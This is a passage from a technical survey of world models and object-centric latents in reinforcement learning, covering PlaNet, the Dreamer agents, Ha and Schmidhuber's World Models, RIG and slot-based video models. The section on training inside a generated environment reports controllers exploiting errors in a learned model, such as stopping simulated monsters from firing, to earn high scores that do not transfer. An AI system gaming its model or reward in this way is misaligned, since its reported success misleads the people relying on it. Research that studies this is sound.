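NLoTM's comparison of patch codes and object codes suggests that the choice of latent matters on actual images too. Both priors are autoregressive transformers and the final image decoder is the same, but samples from the prior over object codes followed the rule more often when backgrounds were textured.

Representation autoencoders use a frozen encoder such as DINOv3, which learned features useful for recognition from unlabelled images. Training fits only a decoder from those features back to pixels. A diffusion model then generates features instead of the usual VAE latents. *Slot-RAE* adds slot attention, which groups the DINOv3 features into slots. A diffusion transformer generates a full feature map from the slots, and the frozen decoder turns the map into an image.

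Features used for recognition lose some pixel detail. On COCO, the original representation autoencoder, which has no slots, had a reconstruction FID of 8.06 but a peak signal-to-noise ratio of only 14.1 decibels, a typical error of about 50 grey levels out of 255. Slot-RAE had an FID of 10.1 and a ratio of 13.9 decibels, so the slots added little pixel error, but a learned measure of perceptual distance nearly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.46.

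*Slot-RAE* tests which features a slot-conditioned diffusion model can reconstruct. Replacing DINOv2 features with DINOv3 features and adding an alignment loss improved the FID from 11.9 to 10.1 and the mean best overlap from 29.1 to 32.3. The loss trains an early layer of the diffusion network to predict the clean features, and leaving it out of the final model raised the FID only to 10.5. Summing the features of several DINOv3 layers raised the FID to 46.4, even though the lower layers add detail that the last one lacks. A larger diffusion network, with 839 million parameters, didn't help either and had an FID of 10.6. All these figures measure reconstruction from the slots of real images, so they are only indirect evidence about how easily a model could learn the density of the features, and no evidence about the density of the slots.

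Slot-RAE also recombines parts, composing scenes by swapping and removing slots inferred from COCO photographs. Removing a person sometimes left hands floating in the scene, because the removed slot had not captured the whole person. In the Slot-RAE paper, composition FID was 50.0 for Slot-RAE and 53.6 for CODA, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured 31.0 for CODA. The two papers evidently used different procedures, so only comparisons within one paper are meaningful. Slot-RAE has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.35 seconds per image on a laptop graphics card compared with 9.4 for CODA. CODA finds objects better, with a mean best overlap of 36.6, but it relies on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images.

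Freezing the encoder before learning the prior also prevents the prior from improving the encoder's inferences. Deng and colleagues' learned prior helped their model infer parts that were almost hidden, but a frozen encoder has to infer such parts without the prior's information about which ones usually go together.

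## What an agent needs to sample

Researchers tested the object models of 2019 to 2023 on whole scenes drawn from the prior. An agent with a world model usually draws a different kind of sample, predicting what would follow from each of its possible actions in the situation it has just observed. How much a poor scene prior harms the agent depends on which kind it uses.

### The argument that planning needs a good prior

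The case for generation in planning has four steps:

1. An agent that plans with a world model, or learns a policy inside one, compares imagined futures by their predicted rewards.
2. The states in those futures come from the model's prior, because there is no observation of the future for the encoder to work on.
3. The networks that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions learn from encoded states and can be badly wrong elsewhere. A search for high predicted reward tends to find the places where they are wrong.
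4. The prior must therefore generate the states that the encoder would have produced if the imagined future had really happened.

A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick one whose reward the model overestimates, even if the model's errors average to zero. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good action sequences, and the model's estimates of their total reward have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will almost always be too high, by about 3.2 on average. With ten sequences, it would be about 1.5 too high on average.

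An agent can also benefit from a world model without sampling from it, in which case the argument doesn't apply. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a VAE to compress each frame of a car-racing game into 32 numbers and a recurrent network to predict the next frame's latent. A tiny linear controller then chose the steering, acceleration and braking. It scored 632 on average with only the current latent as input, and 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game, when it also received the recurrent network's hidden state. The controller didn't need to generate futures because the hidden state already contained enough information about what was likely to happen next.

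### Next states, whole scenes and goals

An agent may need to sample any of three things, and each has its own distribution.

| Sample | Distribution | Cost of a bad sample |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | $p(z_{t+1})$ given the history and the action | The agent misjudges an action |
| Whole scene | $p(z)$ | The agent practises in a situation that cannot occur |
| Goal | $p(z)$, or $p(z)$ given the current scene | The agent wastes practice on an impossible task |

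The models that failed on MNIST-4 and Arrow Room lacked a good distribution over whole scenes, but they could still have been adequate for predicting next states. Suppose the four digits of an MNIST-4 scene drift slowly across the image, and the encoder infers a 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the current frame. A transition model that moves each digit separately without changing its class will keep the combination valid in every later frame, even though the best independent prior over scenes produces a valid combination only 0.29% of the time. The transition model only has to preserve the relations between objects that are already in the first state.

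Interacting objects are a little harder to model. When two balls collide, the next velocity of each depends on the current state of both, so the transition model needs all the objects as input, but it can still draw their new states independently. Independent draws fail only when related things change at random at the same moment. For example, if all four digits jumped together to a new random set of classes, independent transitions would almost always break the rule.

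An agent needs to sample a whole scene when there is no earlier state to build on, for example when a simulated episode starts from nothing. It needs to sample part of a scene when a door opens onto a room it has never observed, since its model then has to generate the room's contents and make them fit together.

### The recurrent state-space model

Many world models predict next states with a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, together with an agent called PlaNet. The model's state has two parts, a deterministic vector $h_t$ that summarises the past and a random vector $z_t$ that describes the present. Each time step works as follows:

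1. A recurrent network computes $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ from the previous state and the previous action.
2. If there is an image $x_t$, the encoder infers the random part by drawing $z_t \sim q(z_t|h_t, x_t)$.
3. If there is no image, a predictor draws $\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t|h_t)$ instead.
4. Further networks predict the reward and, during training, reconstruct the image from $h_t$ and the random part.

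Training uses inferred states throughout. To imagine a future, the agent encodes what it has observed so far and then uses only the predictor. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls a real sequence of states a trajectory and a simulated one a rollout.

The training objective is an ELBO with one reconstruction term and one KL term for each time step:

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_t|h_t,z_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t))\right] \Big)$$

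The KL term ties the inferred state to the predicted state. Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition applies to it too, with everything conditional on the history. Averaged over the images that could follow a given $h_t$, the KL term equals

$$I(x_t;z_t\,|\,h_t) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z_t|h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)),$$

where $q(z_t|h_t)$ is the encoder's output averaged over those images. Suppose a door opens onto a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the encoder records the colour. If the predictor gives each colour a probability of one half, the KL term averages 0.69 nats. All of it is information, because nobody could have predicted the colour. If the predictor gives red 90%, the average rises to 1.20 nats, and the extra 0.51 is mismatch. The predictor is the prior that step 4 of the argument is about, and it has to be right about possible next states, not about all the scenes in the data.

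For a fixed sequence of actions, the mismatch over a rollout is the sum of the one-step mismatches, each averaged over real histories. With 0.1 nats per step, a 12-step rollout has a mismatch of 1.2 nats and a 50-step rollout has 5 nats. The sum applies only to action sequences like those in the data, but a planner searches for better sequences, which may be unlike them.

PlaNet keeps its rollouts short. At every step, it infers the current state and samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions. It rolls each one forward, adds up the predicted rewards, and fits a new distribution over action sequences to the best 100. After ten rounds it takes the first action of the average plan, then starts again with the next image. Each decision requires 120,000 predicted states but no generated images, because the reward network works directly on latents. (Some later planners have no decoder at all.)

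Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six simulated control tasks with images as input. The table compares its scores with those of D4PG, an algorithm that learns without a model, and those of PlaNet's planner using the true simulator.

| Method | Episodes | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 |
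| PlaNet | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 |
| Planner with true simulator | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 |

PlaNet averaged 816 over the six tasks, and the same search with perfect predictions averaged 880. Errors in the learned model therefore lowered the score by about 7%. These tasks show a single moving body or a few simple parts against a plain background, so the results are weak evidence about scenes with many objects.

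A planner can find and exploit errors in its model, and two of PlaNet's design choices bear on this problem. First, PlaNet's state has a random part, and a version without it did not learn the tasks at all. Hafner and colleagues argue that deterministic predictions cannot represent several possible futures and are easy for a planner to exploit, and that noise may add a safety margin. Second, PlaNet trains on episodes it collects with its planner, so the data come to include the states its plans lead to. When it trained only on episodes with random actions, it did worse on every task and failed to solve three of them.

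### Moving the prior toward the encoder

The Dreamer agents use the same kind of model but replace the search with a learned policy. Their second version, DreamerV2, changed the KL term. An ordinary KL term pulls the predictor and the encoder toward each other. Early in training the predictor is poor, so the encoder can lower the KL by discarding information that is hard to predict. *KL balancing*, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), puts more weight on improving the predictor. It did better than the ordinary KL term on 44 Atari games, worse on 6 and equally well on 5.

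DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, splits the KL term into two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{sg}[q]\,\|\,p)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[p])\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution, $p$ is the predictor's, and $\mathrm{sg}$ again means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant. The first loss changes only the predictor and has weight 1, while the second changes only the encoder and has weight 0.1. DreamerV3 therefore mostly moves the prior toward the encoder's distribution, whereas an ordinary VAE keeps the prior fixed and moves only the encoder's distribution.

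The maximum in each loss switches it off once the KL falls below 1 nat, so that training can concentrate on reconstruction. This permits a small mismatch, so in the two-room example a prediction incurs no penalty if it gives each colour at least 37% probability, since $-\ln 0.37$ is about 1.

DreamerV3's random state is a list of categorical variables, and the predictor draws them independently given $h_t$, much as GNM draws its objects independently given the global latent. Any dependence between the variables must come from $h_t$. If two variables both recorded the colour of the room, independent predictions would disagree half the time. The second loss discourages this duplication, because recording the colour twice takes 1.39 nats, while recording it once takes 0.69, which is below the threshold. Hafner and colleagues say that making the states more predictable allows a factorised predictor,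 and therefore fast sampling.

DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from 16-step rollouts, each starting from the encoded state of a real past observation. An actor network chooses the actions, and a critic network estimates the rewards after the rollout ends. The model never has to generate a starting scene, so it avoids the weakness of the object models. The short horizon also limits drift, but it makes learning depend more on the critic. Dreamer's discount factor is 0.997, so if rewards arrive at a steady rate, 95% of their discounted value lies beyond step 16.

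The claim that networks trained on encoded states fail on predicted ones holds only partly for this agent. The reward predictor learns from encoded states and then has to score predicted ones. But the actor and critic learn mainly from predicted states, which are also what they receive in rollouts. The actor receives encoded states in the real environment, so a mismatch between the two kinds of state would hurt its performance there, not in rollouts.

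With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-designed series of easier tasks, and it took nine days on one GPU. Hafner and colleagues removed each of their robustness techniques in turn and found that the KL objective mattered most. In a separate test, they stopped the reconstruction loss from shaping the latents and found that the agent depends mainly on this unsupervised signal and much less on reward prediction.

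Longer rollouts give the policy more simulated experience but also more error. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, trained a simulated car on a mixture of real data and rollouts that began from encoded states. Performance rose and then fell as rollouts got longer, and short rollouts worked best.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduced Dreamer 4, which applies the two-stage recipe of latent diffusion to video. In the second stage, a transformer learns to generate the latents of the next frame from earlier frames and actions, removing noise in four steps. Several choices are there to prevent errors from building up over a long rollout:

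- The transformer predicts the clean latents directly. The usual target for this kind of diffusion model, the difference between data and noise, led to subtle errors that accumulated from frame to frame.
- During rollouts, the model adds a little noise to the past frames before using them, so small flaws in its own output matter less.
- The policy pays a KL penalty for departing from a copy trained to imitate the recorded players. This presumably also keeps it near situations that the world model has learned.

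Dreamer 4 starts its rollouts from recorded video, so it too avoids generating scenes from nothing. It was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It also did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, while using a hundredth of the data.

### Measuring the gap between encoded and predicted states

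The success of the Dreamer agents doesn't show how far their rollouts stray from encoded states. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) measures this on a simpler system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. Its exact solution is available for comparison at every moment. The model encodes the wave's height at 64 points into 32 latent numbers, moves the latents forward step by step, and decodes them. It has no random part, so the prior is a single predicted state, not a distribution.

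In standard training, the decoder only receives latents that come from an observation or are predicted one step ahead of one. In a long forecast, it has to decode latents hundreds of steps from the last observation. Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction adds one loss term. During training, the model runs freely for 128 steps and decodes every latent, and the term penalizes the error against the true wave. The baseline already trained its latents on 128-step rollouts, so only the decoding is new.

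Shah and Shrestha scored forecasts by valid prediction time, the time until the error reaches half of the wave's normal variation. The new loss raised it from 3.87 to 6.97 units without adding parameters. It improved valid prediction time in all ten preregistered configurations, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50, and increased training time by 5 to 10%.

They also measured how far each predicted latent was from the encoding of the true wave at the same moment. They divided this distance by the average distance between the encodings of unrelated waves, so a value of 1 means the prediction is no closer than a random state. After 3.9 units the distance was 0.39 for the baseline and 0.33 with the new loss. Both later approached 1. The model with the new loss also decoded more accurately at equal distances. At a distance of 0.3, its error was 0.28, against 0.38 for the baseline. The latents therefore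 drifted less and the decoder was more accurate on drifted latents, but the experiments don't show how much each contributed.

This distance combines wrong predictions with latents that no real wave would produce, so it doesn't quite measure a prior hole. A predicted latent can be far from the encoding of the true wave and still be an ordinary encoding of some other wave, since any two unrelated waves are about 1 apart. The better decoding at equal distances suggests that some predicted latents were ones no real wave would produce, since the decoder would otherwise have gained little from training on them.

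The gain has also been shown in only one system, where small differences take about 23 units to grow by a factor of $e$. Even the improved forecast is therefore short, and a forecast of no change stays valid for 2.4 units. A model that predicts the wave directly, without latents, reached 7.00 units. The new loss recovered accuracy lost to the latent bottleneck but did not beat a model without one, although an agent that works from camera images may need the bottleneck.

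The benefit for control was smaller still. Shah and Shrestha trained models of a pendulum and a pole on a cart with 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, and a planner used them to choose actions. When the number of passes over the data was fixed, so that less data also meant fewer training updates, the model trained with the new loss scored higher in all 20 paired episodes in every case. When they gave both models the same number of updates, its advantage on the pendulum shrank from between 396 and 1,072 points to between −18 and 13. With the full data, the planner did about as well with either model as with the true dynamics. On tasks this simple, a measurable gap between encoded and predicted states had almost no effect on the agent's performance.

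Other methods also train a model on its own predictions. PlaNet's *latent overshooting* compares predictions made several steps ahead with the encoder's states, without decoding them. It helped several versions of the model, but the final agent did not need it. Shah and Shrestha also decode such multi-step predictions, which seemed to require too much computation for images in 2018.

*SkipWorld* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to robots that navigate by camera. Its planner predicts the view at the end of each candidate path and prefers paths whose final view resembles a picture of the goal. Earlier models of this kind were trained on real past frames but had to plan from generated ones. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on its own generated latents, the average deviation from the correct path fell from 3.33 to 3.26 over four data sets, or 2%. Their full system reached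 3.19 and took 834 seconds per query instead of 2,220. Most of its speed comes from a second network that jumps up to eight steps at once and discards unpromising paths early. They got the 3.33 by retraining the earlier model themselves; its published average is 3.04. They could obtain only a low-resolution part of one data set, which may explain the difference.

### Training inside a generated environment

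The demands on a world model are strongest when it replaces the environment completely. Ha and Schmidhuber tried this with a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games with random actions, trained a VAE on the frames, and trained a recurrent network to predict the next latent and whether the player dies. They then trained the controller entirely inside the recurrent network, in what they call a dream.

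In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that the monsters in the dream never fired, or so that fireballs vanished as they formed, which the real game did not allow. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy leads to states unlike those in the training data, and that the model's predictions are wrong in those states. The controller could exploit these errors more easily because its input included the recurrent network's hidden state, which amounts to access to the game engine's memory.

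Their remedy was a temperature $\tau$ that controls how random the dream is. The recurrent network predicts the next latent as a mixture of several Gaussians, so it can represent distinct events such as a monster firing or holding still. Temperature divides the logarithms of the mixture weights and multiplies the variances. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at $\tau = 1$, lowering $\tau$ to 0.1 raises the odds against firing from 9:1 to about 3.5 billion:1. Raising $\tau$ to 1.15 increases the chance of firing to about 13%.

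| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

At low temperature the monsters in the dream never fire, so nearly every policy gets a perfect score and the controller learns nothing useful. The controller then did slightly worse than random actions in the real game. This is strong evidence that an optimiser exploits a model's errors, and it shows that a high score inside a model can be a poor guide to real performance.

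The results at higher temperatures complicate the conclusion that the prior must match the encoder. A temperature of 1 samples from the distribution that the network learned, but a controller trained at 1.15 transferred better, by 224 steps, or about three standard errors over the 100 test games. The added randomness presumably made the model's errors harder to exploit. The dream was also inaccurate in other ways, such as failing to keep track of the number of monsters. An agent may therefore do well with a prior that is wrong, provided that its errors don't reward bad behaviour.

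*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the Doom experiment as a case of an agent optimising against the quirks of a neural network. The risk is greater in a model that generates many different environments, because it is harder to check every situation. Controllable video models such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3 are an attempt to build such a model. They learn from varied real videos and games and can generate a wide range of scenes that respond to simple actions. In September 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap judged that these models still struggled to simulate the physics of objects precisely, which limited their use for training agents. Many also needed several GPUs to simulate one scene in real time.

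Genie 3 and Dreamer 4 thus have opposite strengths. Dreamer 4 covers a single game and takes its starting situations from recordings, but it predicts what happens next accurately enough to train a policy. Genie 3 can generate new situations but predicts interactions less accurately. An environment generated for training needs both a good distribution over whole scenes and good next-state predictions. A policy will learn the wrong behaviour if simulated cups pass through tables, and even perfect physics is of limited use if every episode starts in the same kitchen.

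### Imagined goals

Some agents sample directly from a VAE's prior. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot arm to learn to reach any situation a person might show it in a photograph. The robot first collects images with a simple exploration policy, and a VAE learns to encode them. To practice, the robot draws a latent from the prior as its goal and tries to bring about an image whose encoding is close to it. The reward is the negative distance between the two latents, so nobody has to write a reward function. The method, called RIG, needs no decoder during practice.

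RIG also uses sampled goals to learn more from each experience. A movement that failed to reach one goal may be a good step toward another, so RIG replaces half of the goals in its stored data with new draws from the prior and recomputes the rewards. When a real robot arm had to push a puck to a target, the puck ended 4.5 centimetres from the target on average with RIG, compared with 14.9 for a method that worked on raw pixels and did not sample goals. RIG needed about 25,000 samples of real experience.

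Because the encoder's latents do not follow the standard Gaussian prior exactly, Nair and colleagues fit a new Gaussian to the encodings, with a separate mean and variance for each entry, and draw goals from it. This corrects errors of position and scale but leaves holes in place. In the earlier example with clusters at +1 and −1, the fitted Gaussian is almost the same as the original, so 38% of the goals would still fall in the empty region around zero. The fitted Gaussian also treats the entries as independent, so it can't capture which values occur together.

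*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) identifies a problem that would remain even if the prior matched the aggregate posterior perfectly. Drawing goals from the prior assumes that the robot can reach every state in the data set at any time. If the puck is red in some episodes and blue in others, half of the goals in an episode with a red puck may show a blue one. Such a goal is a valid scene, but the robot cannot reach it. The robot needs to sample goals from a distribution conditioned on the present scene. The paper's method for learning this distribution is called context-conditioned RIG (CC-RIG).

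*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2025) adds physical constraints to goal sampling. The method draws a set of candidate goals from the prior, scores each for physical plausibility and for whether the robot can reach it from its current state, and picks one with probability proportional to the product of the scores. Aneja and colleagues' noise contrastive prior uses the same kind of reweighting for a different purpose. In simulation, the final distance to the goal fell from 0.22 with plain RIG to 0.10 for reaching, from 0.11 to 0.04 for pushing, and from 0.13 to 0.07 for picking up and placing an object. CC-RIG did worse than plain RIG on all three tasks, with distances of 0.27, 0.14 and 0.27.

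These results don't separate the effect of better goals from that of better latents, because the method also trains a different VAE, with a separate physical part, constraints written for each task, and labels for some physical variables. Bad goals are also less harmful than bad next states. A robot that tries to reach an impossible goal wastes time, but its movements are real, and it can still learn from them using the replacement goals. An agent that trains on impossible next states learns from transitions that can't happen.

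## Object-structured world models in control tasks

The Dreamer agents learn good behaviour from latents that have no separate parts for objects. Describing each object explicitly might help an agent further, since rewards often depend on a few objects and how they touch. For this to help, the model would also have to predict those objects well.

### Early object-based video models

*SCALOR* (2019) extended bounding-box models to video by giving each object a recurrent network that tracks it. At each time step, the model carries its existing objects forward, proposes new ones, and rejects any proposal whose mask overlaps a tracked object too much. G-SWM (2020) belongs to the same family and includes a module for interactions between objects.

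Both models have a prior over the next state, so they can continue a video from a few observed frames. Neither takes an agent's actions as input, so they can't predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020) added actions to SCALOR and used its object latents to train agents to reach goals. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Particle World Models* that models like G-SWM have to match objects between frames after detecting them, which makes complex real videos difficult for them.

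### A policy that reaches but does not grasp

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether object latents improve a Dreamer-style agent. The model, DLPWM, is a VAE that represents an image as a set of particles, each with a position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance vector. A dynamics network predicts the next particles from past particles and actions. The reward predictor, actor and critic each have a network that combines the particles, because a task such as reaching depends on where the arm is relative to the object.

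DLPWM and DreamerV3 were trained on recorded data from two simulated robot tasks, with two random seeds. In the first task, the robot lifts a cube. In the second, it lifts objects that come in three shapes and three colours, and the training data contain seven of the nine combinations. The table shows LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance (lower is better), for reconstructions and 15-step predictions.

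| Data | Reconstruction, DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, DLPWM | Prediction, DreamerV3 | Prediction, DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Seen combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Unseen combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed better and predicted about as well. Neither model did worse on unseen combinations than on seen ones, so this test gives no evidence that object latents help with new combinations.

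Ferraro and colleagues then trained policies on the cube task while continuing to train the world model. With DLPWM, the policy learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it. DreamerV3 earned more reward. The result was the same whether a graph network or a transformer combined the particles.

To find the cause, they examined 39 moments in ten episodes when the arm first touched the object. The object's latents should change only after contact, when the arm is moving it. But the position, scale and appearance latents already shifted during the ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close by. This is an inference error, since the object itself had not changed. It comes at a bad moment, because a gripper needs the cube's position most precisely just before closing on it.

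Ferraro and colleagues only hypothesize that the shift makes the policy fail. They suggest giving the policy a moving average of each particle's latents, but did not test whether steadier latents would lead to successful grasps. Errors in the predicted particles during rollouts could also explain the failure. The experiment shows that good reconstructions and predictions don't guarantee a good policy, but with two seeds per policy and one control task, it is weak evidence about object models in general.

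### Tasks that require comparing objects

*SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) obtained better results with a similar agent. It extracts slots from each video frame, starting from the previous frame's slots. A transformer predicts the next slots from past slots and actions. Its loss is the squared distance between the predicted slots and the encoder's slots for the true next frame, plus the squared pixel error of the decoded frame. During training, the transformer continues from its own predictions, which trains it to handle its errors. As in Dreamer, an actor and a critic learn from short rollouts, here 15 steps long.

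The experiments use eight simulated robot tasks. In four, the target is red or the reddest object. In the other four, the agent has to find the target by comparing the objects, for example by picking out the one whose colour differs from the rest. TD-MPC2 is another model-based algorithm. The "no slots" column gives results for SOLD with an ordinary convolutional encoder in place of its object encoder. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

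| Tasks | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD, no slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target, average | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 89.4 |
| Red target, push | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Red target, pick | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
| Odd one out, average | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 74.6 |
| Odd one out, reach | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Odd one out, pick | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |

Slots help most when the agent has to compare objects. When the target is easy to identify and the hard part is pushing or picking it up, DreamerV3 does better than SOLD. This fits the DLPWM result, since lifting a single cube requires precise contact but no comparison between objects.

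SOLD's success is evidence that object structure helps, but not that sampling does, because its dynamics model outputs a single prediction. With a squared-error loss, the best single prediction is the average of the possible outcomes, which may be a state that the encoder never produces. These simulated tasks presumably contain little randomness once the actions are known, so a single prediction was good enough.

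*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) also predicts a single next set of slots. It improves its slots by using masks from SAM2, a pretrained segmentation model, and gradually reducing its reliance on them during training. In the game Bigfish, this raised the foreground ARI from 0.54 to 0.80. The trained model runs without a segmentation model, but its object structure doesn't come from unlabelled images alone.

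Wang and colleagues trained world models on the first 200 levels of seven Procgen video games, which have procedurally generated levels, and tested 20-step rollouts on 500 unseen levels. Dyn-O had an average Fréchet Video Distance (FVD, the video counterpart of FID) of 361, lower than the 693 for DreamerV3 and the 538 for a version of Dyn-O that predicts image patches instead of slots. By LPIPS, DreamerV3 did better on one game, Caveflyer (0.53 against 0.61).

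Dyn-O also splits each slot into a static part, such as colour, and a dynamic part, such as position. Wang and colleagues produce more varied rollouts by swapping the static parts of two objects, a form of editing rather than sampling.

Dyn-O's policy experiment doesn't use its world model. A model-free algorithm learned three games from fixed latents, with three seeds each. It scored higher with Dyn-O's slots than with features from the pretrained image encoder the slots are built on, by 7.7 to 0.9 on Bigfish, 19.2 to 8.8 on Starpilot and 9.0 to 8.0 on Coinrun. Dyn-O therefore reports both better rollouts and better policies, but neither result depends on the other.

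### Random events for each object

Daniel and colleagues model random events, such as an enemy in a game turning left or right, with a particle model called LPWM. The model gives each particle its own latent action, a vector of seven numbers describing how the particle changes between two frames. Earlier models used one latent action for the whole image, which made it hard to represent several independent events at once.

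LPWM has two networks for latent actions. The inverse dynamics network infers the latent action $a_t$ from the particles before and after the change, and the latent policy predicts it from the earlier particles alone. Training penalizes the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{inv}}(a_t\,|\,z_{t+1}, z_{\le t})\,\|\,p^{\text{policy}}(a_t\,|\,z_{\le t})\big)$$

The inverse dynamics network serves as the encoder and the latent policy as the prior. In a rollout there is no next frame, so the model samples latent actions from the latent policy, and a transformer computes the next particles from them. Because the latent policy is a single Gaussian, the transformer has to map it to separate outcomes, such as left and right. Samples near the boundary between outcomes could still produce something in between, as in an ordinary VAE.

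Daniel and colleagues compared LPWM with a model of the same design and size that uses fixed image patches instead of particles. When generating videos from a first frame and a language instruction, LPWM had an FVD of 47.8 on a set of real robot recordings, compared with 146.9 for the patch model. On videos of a robot moving blocks on a table, LPWM had an FVD of 16.0 and the patch model 26.8. On another robot data set, without instructions, the two were practically equal at 164.

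To control a robot, LPWM generates a future that leads to the goal shown in an image, and a small network translates the latent actions into motor commands. In the simplest of three block-pushing tasks, LPWM succeeded 92.7% of the time, about as often as the best specialised method (94.8%). In the other two it reached 74% and 62%, while the specialised method reached 92% and 89%. One LPWM handled all three tasks, whereas the specialised method trained a separate policy for each. In a simulated scene with drawers and buttons, LPWM beat two other methods on two tasks, with success rates of 100% and 89%, but succeeded only 6% of the time on another task, where one of them reached 81%.

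The patch model doesn't appear in these control comparisons, so they can't show how much the particles contributed.

### Diffusion over slot trajectories

In *SlotDiT*, Plepi and Behnke (2026) isolated the effect of the latents more carefully by training the same kind of diffusion transformer on several kinds of latent, including slots. The models generated robot videos from one image and a written instruction.

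SlotDiT is trained in two stages. First, slot attention learns to group the features of a frozen image encoder into eight or ten slots per frame. Then Plepi and Behnke freeze the slot encoder and train a transformer on windows of ten frames. Each frame's set of slots $S_t$ gets its own noise level, with weight $\alpha_t$ on the slots and $\sigma_t$ on the noise $\epsilon_t$. The transformer learns to predict $\alpha_t\epsilon_t - \sigma_t S_t$, from which one can recover the clean slots. Because noise levels vary by frame, clean frames can serve as history for noisy ones, so the same transformer can continue from one observed frame or from several that it generated itself.

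SlotDiT's transformer processes all slots in all ten frames together, so when the model samples a motion of the robot arm toward a particular block, that block's slot can move with it. The model learns a joint distribution over future slots given the first scene and the instruction. It takes the first scene from an image, so it doesn't need to sample one.

One comparison model, TextOCVP, uses the same slots but predicts future frames with an autoregressive transformer and no diffusion. The table gives results on LanguageTable-Synthetic, a simulated tabletop where a robot is told to move one of four coloured blocks close to another. For the judged success rate, a vision-language model views six frames of each generated video and decides whether the robot completed the task.

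| Latents and predictor | FVD | Judged success | Success in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's VAE, diffusion | 39.0 | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| VAE trained on the same images, diffusion | 42.4 | 43.1% | 10.5% |
| VAE aligned with DINOv2 features, diffusion | 65.9 | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| VideoVAE, which compresses frames jointly, diffusion | 32.4 | 55.8% | 21.0% |
| DINOv2 features, diffusion | 105.7 | 14.7% | – |
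| Slots without diffusion (TextOCVP) | 150.3 | 25.9% | 43.5% |
| Slots with diffusion (SlotDiT) | 83.3 | 79.7% | 74.5% |
| Slots from the true future | – | – | 75.0% |

In the control test, SlotDiT generates the next nine sets of slots, and a separate inverse dynamics model infers the action between each pair of consecutive frames. The robot executes the actions, the encoder processes the new image, and the cycle repeats for up to 200 steps. The system uses the sampled future as its plan and doesn't search over alternatives, so a bad sample leads directly to a bad action.

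The last row of the table uses slots from the future that an expert policy would produce in the simulator, so it shows how well the system could do with perfect predictions. SlotDiT succeeds in 74.5% of 200 test episodes, one success fewer than in that row. The failures in the remaining quarter of episodes come from other parts of the system, such as the slot encoder and the inverse dynamics model.

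Structure and sampling both contributed. Slots without diffusion reached 43.5%, diffusion on the best VAE latents reached 21.0%, and the two together reached 74.5%. Replacing the slots with a single 512-number vector for the whole scene lowered judged success from 79.7% to 12.7%.

Video quality was a poor guide to control. VideoVAE had the best FVD but failed four times out of five. The judge also rated VideoVAE well ahead of TextOCVP, although TextOCVP succeeded twice as often in control.

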